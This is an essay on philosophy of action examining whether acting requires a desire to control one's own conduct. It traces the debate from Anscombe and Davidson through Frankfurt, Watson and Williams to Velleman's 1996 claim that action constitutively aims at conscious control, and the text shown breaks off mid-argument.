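# Does acting require a desire to control one's own conduct?

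## What the question asks

Philosophers of action study the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in her or to her. Suppose a woman on a pavement bumps into the man behind her. If she was jumping back to avoid a car, the bump is part of something she did, even though she never meant to touch him. If she bumped into him because of a dizzy spell, she did nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a similar pair of cases. They are easy to tell apart, but it is harder to say what the difference consists in. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising my arm once we take away the arm's mere upward movement. Something must remain because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out, my arm can also go up when somebody tickles me in my sleep.

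Most accounts of action mention the person's desires, beliefs or intentions, whatever those happen to be. A few philosophers hold that a being acts only if it has one particular desire or aim, to be in conscious control of what it does, and that without this aim it would move about but never act. The clearest statement of this view is J. David Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), which calls the aim "autonomy". Most of the key words in the claim have technical meanings.

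### Action, desire, aim, reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Both definitions depend on what counts as acting. Most analytic philosophers adopted Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson's view that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. For example, someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. On their view, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally.

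Acting can be defined loosely or strictly. In a loose sense, ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act, while a fire burning a log does not. Velleman wants to understand what he calls full-blooded action, in which a person exercises agency completely, and not everything we ordinarily call acting. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four levels: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human beings. A desire for control might well be necessary for autonomous human action but absent from the spider, so the answer depends largely on which level is meant. Alfred Mele, who defends the view that desires, beliefs and intentions cause actions, complains that critics fault theories of plain intentional action for leaving out self-controlled or autonomous agency, which those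 theories were never meant to explain.

Philosophers mostly use "desire" for any state that moves someone to act, whether or not she feels anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire, the most widely held theory is that if Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea are a side effect. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes a similar account, which identifies desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action. Velleman uses the word "inclination" for motivational states of every kind. So the claim that all agents desire control does not mean that they all long for it. This makes the claim easier to believe but less informative, since a bare disposition to keep track of what one is doing gives little ground for predicting what an agent will go on to ask for.

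An aim is what a piece of behaviour, or a mental state, is for. People choose many of their aims, as when someone sets out to buy bread, but an aim can also belong to a psychological mechanism. Velleman's model is belief. He argues that our cognitive faculties work to make us accept what is true, even when we would rather not know. Such an aim is sub-agential, meaning that nobody has to adopt it as a goal. Velleman thinks that whatever aim makes behaviour into action must be sub-agential, because only a being that is already an agent can adopt goals.

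"Reason for action" has two uses. In one, a reason explains why someone acted. Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. Davidson called this pair of desire and belief the "primary reason" and held that it both causes and explains the action. Larry may also have wanted a cream soda and believed that Gus had some, but if that played no part in getting him there, it isn't why he went. In the other use, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A gas leak is a reason to leave the house even for someone asleep upstairs. Velleman's paper is mainly about reasons of this second kind and whether they depend on what a person already wants. He brings in the aim of conscious control to help answer that question.

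### Three ways of wanting control

An agent might want control over its conduct because it could not be an agent without that desire, because control helps it get other things it wants, or because it happens to value control for its own sake.

A desire is constitutive if a being must have it in order to be an agent. Games supply the usual comparison. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, observes that someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but makes no effort towards checkmate is not really playing chess. She may also want to enjoy herself or to teach her opponent a new move, and she could drop either wish and still be playing. He defines a constitutive aim in two parts. A kind of event or attitude A constitutively aims at a goal G if and only if

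- (i) every instance of A aims at G, and
- (ii) aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A.

Part (ii) is easy to overlook. If everyone who ever played chess hoped to enjoy the game, that hope would satisfy (i) but not (ii), because a game played without it would still be chess. Similarly, finding that every agent wants control would not show that wanting control is what makes them agents.

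A thirsty man reaching for a cup illustrates how a desire for control could be constitutive of action. If Velleman is right, thirst alone could move his hand to the cup, but the reaching would not be a full-blooded action without an inclination towards conscious control.

A surgeon's desire to control her hands is normally instrumental. She wants that control because she wants the patient to live, and if a machine stitched better than she does, she would have no reason to do the stitching herself.

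Some people want control over themselves for its own sake. A man might refuse alcohol, with no worry about his health or reputation, because he hates not being in command of himself. His brother might drink because he enjoys not being in command, and he is an agent too.

In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) finds that people also value autonomy in different ways. A strict follower of Jeremy Bentham, for whom only pleasant feeling is good in itself, can value it only as a means. Autonomy can also have what Darwall calls personal value, which means that it matters to someone as her own projects do, beyond any benefit to her. Neither way of valuing autonomy shows that an agent must want it. The first is more misleading, because control over one's conduct is useful for almost any goal. Nearly every agent might therefore want it as a means, but that would not satisfy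 part (ii) of the definition.

### What people call autonomy

"Autonomy" was first a political word for the right of states to run their own affairs. Darwall notes that English speakers began to apply it to individuals only in the nineteenth century, and that they already meant different things by it.

In Velleman's 1996 sense, controlling your conduct means consciously directing it through knowledge of what you are doing. He imagines a child brushing a glass off a table, and your hand shooting out to catch it before you have fully realised that it is falling. Then an older child holds up the glass and calls to you to catch it, and you do. Both catches have a goal and involve hand-eye coordination, but you knowingly direct only the second.

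Self-government is more demanding, since it requires guidance by principles, plans or values that count as one's own. Harry Frankfurt connected it with having desires about one's desires, such as wanting a certain motive to be the one that moves you. Michael Bratman connects it with lasting policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Darwall distinguishes cases by whether a person is guided by her most cherished values, her moral convictions, or the reasons she believes to be weightiest. He sets all of these apart from "agential autonomy", which a person has whenever her behaviour is genuinely her own action. Agential autonomy is the closest of Darwall's categories to what Velleman is trying to explain.

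An agent is independent to the extent that others do not direct, correct or stop what it does. In everyday speech, "self-control" usually means resisting temptation, as when a person keeps to what she has judged best despite her own strong desire to do otherwise. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without supervision.

A being can have one of these without another. Darwall describes a middle-aged daughter back at her parents' house, where they press her to eat her broccoli despite her protests. If she gives in, she eats it knowingly and deliberately, so she has conscious control, but she lacks independence at that table. A robot vacuum cleaner cleans a flat with nobody watching, which is all that the engineer's sense requires, but presumably it doesn't know what it is doing, and it stops when its owner presses a button. Velleman remarks in a footnote that even a robot can control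 whether its hand moves. He is interested in control over the motive as well as the movement, as when someone controls whether she moves her hand *out of a desire to save the glass*.

### The argument in four steps

To get from the bare fact that a being acts to the conclusion that it wants independence, one needs something like the following:

1. Acting involves conscious control of what one is doing.
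2. A being cannot have conscious control of what it is doing without aiming at it.
3. That aim is a desire that all agents share.
4. That desire extends to independence, so that an agent also wants others not to direct, correct or stop it.

In the paper, Velleman argues for the first three steps but not the fourth. He is tentative even about the aim itself, calling his initial remarks on it "merely suggestive at best".

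Each of the four steps could be false even if the other three were true. A possible counterexample to step 1 is a driver who covers ten miles of a familiar road while thinking about something else. She has surely done something, but it is doubtful whether she was consciously directing it. Velleman can reply that her driving was less than full-blooded action. That reply is fair, but it defends the step by narrowing what "acting" covers.

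Step 2 is not obvious either, since people do many things without aiming to, such as casting a shadow. Bernard Williams put a sharper case to Velleman, that of someone who tries to let her reflexes take over and fails. She is in conscious control while aiming not to be. Velleman answers that she is still aiming at control while also trying, at a different level, to relax that effort.

Step 3 would fail if the aim belonged to a mechanism, in the way that sweating aims to keep the body's temperature steady. No one would call that aim a desire of the person who sweats. How serious a problem this is for Velleman depends on how broadly desire can be understood, and he uses "inclination" very broadly.

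Step 4 looks like the weakest of the four. An orchestral violinist can be acutely aware of every bow stroke and direct it accordingly without wanting to be rid of the conductor. Conscious control is a relation between an agent and her own behaviour, while independence is a relation between her and other people, so it would take a separate argument to get from a desire for one to a desire for the other.

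### Some aim, or one aim

"Every action has some aim" is easy to confuse with "there is some aim that every action has". Logicians mark the difference by the order of the quantifiers:

- ∀a ∃g (a aims at g): for every action a, there is a goal g at which a aims.
- ∃g ∀a (a aims at g): there is a goal g at which every action a aims.

Even if every action has some aim, it doesn't follow that all actions share the same aim, just as every letter in a mailbag can have an address without all of them having the same address. The reverse inference is valid, because if all actions share an aim, then each action has an aim.

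Almost everyone accepts that every action has some aim or other. The claim that action has a constitutive aim is much stronger, because it requires all actions to share an aim. Katsafanas regards this as the hardest thing for such a theory to show, since walking to a shop, robbing one and brushing one's teeth seem to have so little in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kieran Setiya holds that each action has only its own particular end, with no aim common to them all. Velleman argues for a shared aim separately rather than inferring it from the weaker claim. He accepts that goals vary from action to action and points out that even a reflex catch has one, but he argues that full-blooded action needs an additional goal. Philip Clark later argued against him using the distinction between every action having some aim and all actions sharing one.

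The strong claim would be trivially true if it named the common aim with a word that just means "whatever this action aims at", such as "success". Success for a man buying bread is having bread, and success for a burglar is getting away with the silver, so their aims differ even though the same word describes both. Velleman makes this objection to one reading of the ancient doctrine that every action aims at the good. If "good" means only "whatever would make the action succeed", the doctrine identifies no common goal, just as nobody could set out on a hunt knowing only that she was after "the quarry". Conscious control is at least a candidate for a common aim, because one can say what it is without first saying that actions aim at it.

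The same kind of mistake can occur with control itself. Even if an agent aims, in each thing she does, to be in control of *that* thing, it doesn't follow that she has a standing desire to control all of her conduct. Velleman writes, more modestly, of an inclination towards being in conscious control of one's next move. A person could have that inclination every time she acts and still be glad to fall asleep at night or to let a dentist work on her teeth.

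## 1957 to 1992: what an agent adds to desire and belief

In the 1950s and early 1960s many philosophers, under Wittgenstein's influence, denied that people's reasons cause what they do. A. I. Melden thought that if desires caused our conduct, each of us would be a "helpless victim" of events inside us. Donald Davidson replied that reasons do cause actions, and he convinced most philosophers of action, who came to call his view the standard story. Thirty years later Velleman returned to a worry much like Melden's. He accepted that reasons are causes but thought the standard story gave the person herself nothing to do, and he tried to fix this by adding one more desire. The aim of conscious control, which he proposed in 1996, grew out of that attempt.

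### Reasons as causes

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, collects the papers that made the case, beginning with one of 1963. He starts from the thought that when someone acts for a reason, something about the action appeals to him. He calls the desire in a primary reason a "pro attitude", a label he also uses for a sense of duty or a sudden urge, and he sets two conditions on the pair of desire and belief:

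- A pair R is someone's primary reason for doing A, under a description d, only if R consists of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under d, has it.
- A primary reason for an action is its cause.

He needs the phrase "under a description" because wanting light explains why the woman in the burglar case turned on the light but not why she alerted the burglar.

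Melden rejected the second condition. His example was a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, and Melden thought this setting was enough to explain the movement as signalling. Davidson replies that the driver could have had that reason without acting on it, for example if he was waving to a friend. If he raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal, something further must be true, and Davidson thinks causation is the only promising account of it. His argument depends on the lack of a promising alternative, so it would lose its force if someone produced one.

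Davidson argues that having one's actions caused does not make one a "helpless victim", because some causes have no agents. A person's own wants and beliefs are causes of this kind, and when they cause what he does, nobody is forcing him to do it. People tend to miss this because they assume that every cause is the work of some agent, so that if I did not cause my own action, something else must have forced me into it.

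### The climber

A desire and a belief can cause the very movement they give a person reason to make without the person acting intentionally. Davidson takes an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted this death and his attempt caused it, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that, for someone to act intentionally, events must unfold roughly as the person had reasoned they would, which seems to handle this case.

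In a 1973 paper, Davidson added a case that he thought was much harder. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He had a reason to let go, and that reason caused his hands to open, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

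One might require that the climber's want and belief first cause a further want, to loosen his hold. Davidson thinks this would not help, because the further want could unnerve the climber too, so we would still have to say *how* it must cause the loosening. Davidson despairs of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, though he still holds that there is one.

His point about the further want applies to any attempt to complete the standard story by adding another desire, including a desire for conscious control. The climber could have that desire too, and the prospect of coolly deciding to let go might be what makes his hands shake. He seems to lack control itself, and even a strong desire for control would not guarantee that he had it.

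### What the agent knows

The climber also learns that he has let go by feeling the rope run, much as his companion does. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that people don't normally find out about their own intentional actions like this. A woman writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing without watching her hand, though she would have to look to learn whether the chalk had left a mark. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. If someone asks a man why he is sawing Smith's plank and he sincerely answers that he didn't know it was Smith's, he was not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even if he was intentionally sawing a plank.

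She also thought that this knowledge has an unusual relation to the action it is about. Suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists could be identical. But if both say "butter" and the man has picked up margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper's mistake is in what he did. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing is more like the shopper's list, because he uses it in producing the action.

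Philosophers used Anscombe's observation against Davidson, arguing that we learn about causes from experience, so reasons known without evidence cannot be causes. Davidson accepts that people usually need no evidence about their own reasons, but denies that this stops those reasons from being causes. He also thinks such knowledge can fail. You may believe you are poisoning Charles to spare him pain when you have picked up the poisoned cup yourself. Or you may be poisoning him but be wrong about why, because you also want him out of the way. Elsewhere he describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he is making it intentionally.

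The carbon-copy example shows that someone can do a thing intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. But the man does know that he is writing and that he is trying to make ten copies. The example is therefore consistent with a weaker claim, that anyone who acts intentionally knows what he is doing under some description. It would be hard to find a counterexample to that claim.

Even the stronger claim would be only that agents have certain knowledge, not that they want it. Anscombe compared this knowledge to people's ability to say where their limbs are, which doesn't depend on wanting to know. To derive a desire from her observation, one would have to argue that agents have this knowledge because they want it, as Velleman later did.

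### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt proposed a different addition in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. For example, he imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take it. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

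Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stop, and he wants that desire to determine what he does. When the craving moves him instead, he feels that a force other than himself has made him take the drug. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have some desire to stay off the drug, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

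According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he hated wanting it, yet Frankfurt says that he takes it freely and has made his will his own. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, describes the willing and unwilling addicts as equally lacking in control but differing in whether what they do expresses who they are. He defends Frankfurt's verdict that only the willing addict is morally responsible. If Sripada's description is right, what Frankfurt adds to desire and belief is not control, because an addict can approve wholeheartedly of a motive he could not have resisted.

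Frankfurt's wanton has no second-order volitions, but Frankfurt allows that he can reason about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict can sell his bicycle, arrange to meet a dealer and hide the packet from his sister, and it would be strange to deny that he *did* these things. Frankfurt counts small children and all non-human animals as wantons, and he doesn't call wantons persons, but he accepts that they act. If the claim were that acting requires caring which of one's desires one acts on, the wanton would be a good counterexample, at least for ordinary intentional action.

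But Frankfurt specified only that the wanton has no preference among his motives. The wanton could still want to know what he is doing, or want to direct it. If he forgot, halfway up the dealer's stairs, what he had come for, he might well stop and try to remember. A counterexample to Velleman's later claim would have to be a more thorough wanton, someone who makes plans and carries them out with no inclination even to keep track of them. It is disputed whether such a being could exist, and even if one did, Velleman could still say that its actions were less than full-blooded.

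### Watson's regress

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson asked why second-order volitions should count as the person's own when first-order desires do not, given that they are just more desires. The unwilling addict wants to stop, and wants that desire to determine what he does. Suppose he is indifferent to this second desire, and regards it as something his mother drilled into him. He is then a wanton about his second-order desires. If he needs a third-order volition to make the second-order one his own, he will need a fourth to make the third his own, and so on without end.

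Frankfurt had anticipated this regress of higher-order desires and said that a person can end it by identifying himself "decisively" with a desire. Watson found this arbitrary. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to move to a higher order of desire, it doesn't explain why stopping there makes the desire the person's own. If it is more than that, it is what the analysis was supposed to explain. I think the objection is right as far as it goes, but it challenges Frankfurt's analysis, not the plain fact that people feel some of their motives are foreign to them.

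Watson suggested that a person identifies with the desires that match his values, meaning his judgements about what is worth having or doing. Velleman replied that people can be estranged from their values too. Someone may be repelled by his own materialism while it still shapes what he buys and whom he envies. So replacing desires with values does not by itself solve the problem.

### Velleman's missing agent

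Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Thinking it over later, he realises that grievances built up over weeks had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his words. His desires caused a decision and the decision caused his behaviour, without anything as freakish as the climber's nerves in between. He may still feel that the decision formed in him without his making it, and he says that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

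One can set out the argument that Velleman builds on such cases in six steps:

1. In full-blooded action the person does at least two things. She forms an intention in the light of her reasons, and she moves her body to carry it out.
2. In the standard story, a desire and a belief cause the intention and the intention causes the movement. All of this can happen in someone who does neither of those two things.
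3. A person is not an extra cause over and above the events in her mind and body, so something among those events must do what we describe her as doing.
4. Part of what she does is to step back from her motives and decide which to act on. A motive that is under review cannot at the same time be what drives the review.
5. So her part must fall to a motive that drives practical thought and never comes up for review itself.
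6. The desire to act in accordance with reasons is such a motive.

The desire in step 6 is supposed to work by adding its strength to other motives. If desires could be measured, a woman's desire to stay in bed might have strength 5 and her desire to catch a train strength 4. If these were her only motives, she would stay in bed. But she might also have a desire of strength 2 to act in accordance with reasons. If she judges that she has better reason to catch the train, this desire adds its strength to her desire to catch it, and together they outweigh her desire to stay in bed by 6 to 5. We would ordinarily say that she threw her own weight behind catching the train, and Velleman thinks her doing so consists in this desire adding its strength.

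The friendship case is the main support for step 2, but it is less clear than it looks. The other man could rightly say "You broke this off", and few people would accept "My resentment did it" as a defence. Velleman can agree, because he allows that the shouting is action of a lesser kind. But then the case shows only that the standard story does not distinguish the lesser kind of action from the better kind, and Mele's complaint about such criticisms applies.

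Hornsby argues in *Agency and Alienation* that the standard story is wrong even about resentful and half-hearted agents, so there is no point in adding to it. She thinks Velleman's problem arises because he looks for the agent among the states and events inside a person, where no one could find a human being. On her plainer account, a woman raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it, in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it, and it rises because she tries. When the hand of someone with anarchic hand syndrome moves against their will, they are not exercising that capacity.

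This account gives the right result for the climber, who was not exercising his capacity to let go. But it relies on the idea of "exercising a capacity to raise one's arm", which is close to what we were trying to understand, and Hornsby admits that the account is circular. Whether the circularity is a fault depends on whether one thinks agency can be explained in terms of anything else. Velleman thinks it can, and describes his task as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

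Robert Wallace shares that ambition but doubts step 3. In *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, he groups Velleman's proposal with Frankfurt's and Watson's as attempts to let some part of the mind stand in for the agent. Even if a desire did everything we credit an agent with doing, one could still ask why that counts as the agent doing it. Similarly, a manager whose deputy signs all the letters in her absence hasn't signed any of them herself. Velleman answers that we already talk this way about the body. A man digests his dinner because his digestive system digests it, and no one thinks he must also do some separate digesting himself.

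The comparison shows that what a part does can count as something the whole person does. But digestion is also a standard example of something that happens in us without our acting, so the comparison doesn't explain what makes the work of one inner system an *action* of the person when the work of her stomach is not.

### Whether anyone can disown the new desire

Velleman's proposal is better than Frankfurt's only if people cannot stand back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons the way the unwilling addict stands back from his craving. Velleman thinks they cannot, at least while they remain agents. A woman might be tired of always needing a reason, and see her own reasonableness as a tic she picked up at a strict school. If she considers whether to go on being moved by it and concludes that she had better not, she has looked for reasons and been guided by them, so the desire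 she meant to disown was at work throughout. She could perhaps suppress it altogether, but then nothing in her would weigh one motive against another, and she would no longer be an agent.

She does seem to be stuck with the desire for as long as she reasons about it, but it is less obvious that this makes the desire hers in Frankfurt's sense. People who speak only one language have to use it even to denounce it, and they may still be sincere. Flummer (2011), in *Alien Attributions and the Possibility of Missing the Mark*, argues that Velleman's case against Frankfurt also works against Velleman's own account.

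Velleman would reply that if the woman herself disowns her need for reasons, something in her must be doing the disowning, and that it can only be the desire to act in accordance with reasons. But he needs an argument for "only", because envy of her sister or plain exhaustion might be driving the review. Step 4 supports the claim that each time someone reviews her motives, some motive drives the review and is not then under review itself. Step 5 is the stronger claim that the same motive drives the review every time. Inferring step 5 from step 4 is the same mistake as inferring "there is some aim that every action has" from "every action has some aim". A person's motives might take turns, just as two doctors can examine each other even though neither can be both doctor and patient in the same examination.

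Velleman can close the gap by arguing that thinking about what to do, as opposed to daydreaming about it, means letting the outcome depend on which reasons turn out to be better. Someone whose envy fixed the result in advance would not really be deliberating. I find this fairly persuasive, but it supports only the more modest claim that anyone who deliberates has some concern to follow reasons. It leaves open whether people have that concern when they act without deliberating.

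The desire also has to settle conflicts between motives and be one that no agent could lose, and these two requirements seem to call for different versions of it. To settle the choice between the bed and the train, it must be a desire to act on the *better* reason. But someone can stop caring about that and remain an agent. A man at a party may know that he has better reason to go home, not care, and stay because he is enjoying himself. He still acts for *a* reason, so perhaps no agent could lose the desire to act for some reason or other. That weaker desire could not settle the choice between the bed and the train, since there is some reason for each.

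How informative the proposal is also depends on what reasons are. In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman (1989) had already based an account on a different-sounding desire, the desire to know and understand what one is doing. He imagines you walking up Fifth Avenue when you suddenly realise you can't remember why. You may be heading home or just taking a stroll. You stop until you remember, and he thinks you stop because you want to understand what you are doing and, for the moment, don't.

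Velleman uses the same desire to explain Anscombe's knowledge without observation. If you want to know what you are doing, one way to succeed is to do what you already expect to do. Your expectation then helps to make itself true, so you do not need to watch yourself to find out. In the 1992 paper, Velleman takes a person's reasons to be the considerations in light of which an action would make sense to her, so wanting to act in accordance with reasons is much the same as wanting to do what makes sense. The man who lost his friend did not understand his own conduct in this way, because he thought he had come to patch up a quarrel.

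## 1996: Velleman's case that every action aims at conscious control

In 1992 Velleman traced the agent's part in action to a desire to act in accordance with reasons, so his account was only as clear as the idea of a reason. Four years later, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he asked what makes a consideration a reason for someone to act, and whether it has to appeal to something that person already wants. He introduces the aim of conscious control only near the end, as the last part of his answer, and spends about eight of the paper's 33 pages on it.

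### Owen Wingrave and the army

Philosophers were debating this question in terms drawn from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), which distinguishes two readings of the sentence "A has a reason to do X". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if doing X would serve one of A's motives, while on the external reading it can be true whatever A's motives are. Philosophers also speak of internal and external reasons, and Velleman uses "internalism" for the view that all reasons are internal.

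Williams includes in a person's "subjective motivational set" not only cravings but also loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response. He also denies that every desire gives its owner a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they haven't yet thought through what their own motives would lead them to do. Roughly, A has a reason to do X only if A could reach a motive for doing X by deliberating soundly from A's current motives.

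For an external claim, Williams turns to a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no sound thinking from his own motives would bring him round. Suppose his family know this and still insist that there is a reason for him to join. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

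1. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain his intentional actions. The bare truth of the family's claim could not explain anything Owen did, because they hold it to be true even while he has no motive to enlist.
3. If Owen came to *believe* that family honour was a reason, the belief could move him. But he would then have a new motive, and the internal reading would fit him.
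4. So a defender of external reasons must say that Owen would come to have this belief and motive if he deliberated correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could take him from those to a motive for enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, then he could not have reached the new motive by deliberating.

Williams concludes that external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He allows that Owen's family may call him selfish or inconsiderate, but says that calling him irrational is "bluff".

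Velleman condenses the case for internalism into two premises. A reason must be able to sway anyone who considers it rationally, and a person can be swayed only by considerations about how to get something he wants, or would want if he learned that he could have it. Together these premises seem to imply that a person's reasons depend on what he wants. Christine Korsgaard had found a gap in this argument in 1986. If family honour does not move Owen, it may not be a reason for him, or he may be failing to consider it rationally. His motives might therefore determine whether he is rational without affecting what his reasons are.

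Velleman accepts her point but thinks that anyone who relies on it has a lot to prove. To say that Owen is irrational unless family honour moves him, one has to show that everybody ought to care about family honour, and the same goes for morality or one's own future good. Velleman thinks "it's going to be awfully hard" to show this, though he doesn't claim it's impossible, and he calls himself a fainthearted externalist.

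### Why "whatever there is reason to do" is not yet an aim

A defender of external reasons might try to avoid the burden by not naming anything in particular that agents must care about. She could say that a rational agent is simply inclined to do whatever reasons support, which hardly seems to need justifying. Williams had already considered this reply and thought it only postponed the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen believes when he comes to believe that there is reason for him to enlist. If he believes that he would want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, we are back to the claim we were trying to understand.

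Velleman suspects that his own objection is related to this one, though he admits that he doesn't fully understand the passage in Williams. He distinguishes formal aims from substantive ones. An aim is formal if we can describe it only as the aim of the activity, and substantive if we can describe it in some other way. Winning is the formal aim of every competitive game, while the substantive aim of chess is checkmate. If a game had only the formal aim of winning, nothing would count as winning it.

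He then applies this to practical reasoning, or thinking about what to do. Saying that its aim is to work out what to do is either wrong or only formal. If that means ending up doing something or other, it is wrong, because the point of such thinking is to do some things and not others. If it means finding *the* thing to do, it is only formal, since "the thing to do" is just a name for whatever such thinking is trying to find. "The best thing to do" has the same problem unless "best" means something definite, like "most beneficial to everyone", and then somebody has to show why everyone should care about that. Saying that practical reasoning aims at rational action is circular, because a rational action, in the general sense, is one that competent practical reasoning would produce, and competence is being good at achieving the aim. Velleman compares this to teaching someone a game by telling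 him that the object is to make a competent showing.

The same objection applies to the desire Velleman proposed in 1992, which was a desire to act in accordance with reasons. The object of that desire is merely formal until something else settles what reasons are. In 1992 he said they were considerations in light of which an action would make sense. In 1996 he wants an aim that has content of its own but that nobody has to justify having.

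### An inclination that separates agents from everything else

Suppose that all reasons for acting influence people through one inclination, and that a being without this inclination would not be an agent. Then reasons apply only to those who have the inclination, as an internalist would expect, but they still apply to every agent. No one needs to argue that people ought to have the inclination. A being that lacked it would not be making a mistake, because reasons for acting apply only to agents.

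Velleman therefore needs an inclination that is constitutive of agency, not just very common. If even a few agents lacked it, either the reasons would not apply to them or someone would have to show that they were at fault for lacking it, and the dispute between Williams and Korsgaard would start again.

Needing such an inclination is not evidence that it exists. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, describes his method as inference to the best explanation. He does not claim to have proved that action has a constitutive aim. He thinks the idea is credible because it explains things that are otherwise hard to explain, such as how reasons can depend on a person's having *some* motive without depending on which particular things she wants. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it will only persuade people who agree that there is something to explain.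 If Williams was right about Owen, reasons do depend on what particular people want, and there is no need for an inclination that all agents share.

### Belief, and a chess player who wants to lose

Velleman's model for such an inclination is belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Williams was the first to say, in 1973, that belief "aims at truth". He meant several fairly modest things, for instance that we assess beliefs as true or false and that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Velleman means something stronger. Someone who believes that it is raining regards this as true, but so, in a way, does someone who supposes it for the sake of argument or imagines it. Velleman thinks these attitudes differ in their purpose. We suppose things to explore a possibility, and we imagine them to excite our desires or to satisfy them in fantasy.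 To believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it if and only if it is true.

Velleman illustrates the difference with an example from Williams, in which two men daydream about assassinating the prime minister, whom both imagine to be Lord Salisbury. One wrongly thinks that Salisbury is prime minister, while the other knows that he isn't but makes it part of the story. Their mental images could be exactly alike. Velleman would say that only the first man believes that Salisbury is prime minister, because only he accepts it in an attempt to get the prime minister's identity right.

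A person's cognitive faculties can aim to accept the truth even if she doesn't share that aim. A mother who badly wants to think that her son is innocent may refuse to read the newspapers. She doesn't care about having a true belief, but her mind still responds to evidence, so she has to avoid it. Velleman calls her indifference second-order because it concerns the outcome of an ongoing attempt to accept the truth. Without that attempt, she would have hopes or fantasies about her son but no beliefs, and evidence would give her no reason to believe anything. He infers that it is a mistake to ask whether evidence is an internal or an external reason. Its status as a reason depends on an inclination, but one that every believer has.

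He makes the same point about chess. A man playing a sensitive eight-year-old may want to lose. To lose a game he must be playing one, so he has to keep pursuing checkmate, "however insincerely or ineffectually", while hoping that the attempt fails. As long as he does, he can have reasons to sacrifice a pawn. If he starts pushing the pieces around at random, the child's complaint will change from "You're letting me win" to "You're not playing any more". Reasons for sacrificing pawns then no longer apply to him, and he isn't irrational to ignore them. In 2004 Velleman made a similar point about a footballer who tries to lose. If the footballer stops trying to fail at winning and just tries to lose, he no longer has a game to lose.

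This is a little strained, because it is hard to see the man as still trying to checkmate the child, even insincerely, when he leaves his queen where she can take it. Perhaps he is only pretending to try. Velleman needs the idea that someone can pursue an aim at one level while working against it at another, because he uses it again to answer Williams's objection to the aim of control.

Katsafanas raises a more general doubt about the comparison. It isn't surprising that chess has constitutive features, because its rules define it and specify what counts as success. Action has no such rules, so it isn't clear why we should think it has any constitutive features. He also points out that one can play chess for a draw, so strictly the aim of the game is checkmate or a draw. If we can misstate the aim of a game whose rules anyone can look up, we can presumably misstate the aim of action even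 more easily. The comparison illustrates the kind of aim Velleman is looking for, but he still has to show that action has one.

### What the reflex catch lacks

He looks for it by comparing pairs of cases in which nearly the same behaviour occurs with and without the agent's full participation. One pair is your reflexive catch of the falling glass and your intentional catch when the older child calls to you. Velleman adds a pair about a smile. An old friend walks unexpectedly into your office, and your eyes widen and you smile before you can do anything about it. On another day you see her coming across the quad. You start to react the same way, but now you have time to shape the reaction into an expression of surprise.

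An ordinary goal is not sufficient for full-blooded action and, it seems, not necessary either, although people tend to think that action is behaviour with any goal at all. Your reflexive catch has a goal, to stop the glass from smashing, but is not a full-blooded action. Your smile in the office has no goal, and Velleman thinks that you could turn it into a full-blooded action just by taking control of it.

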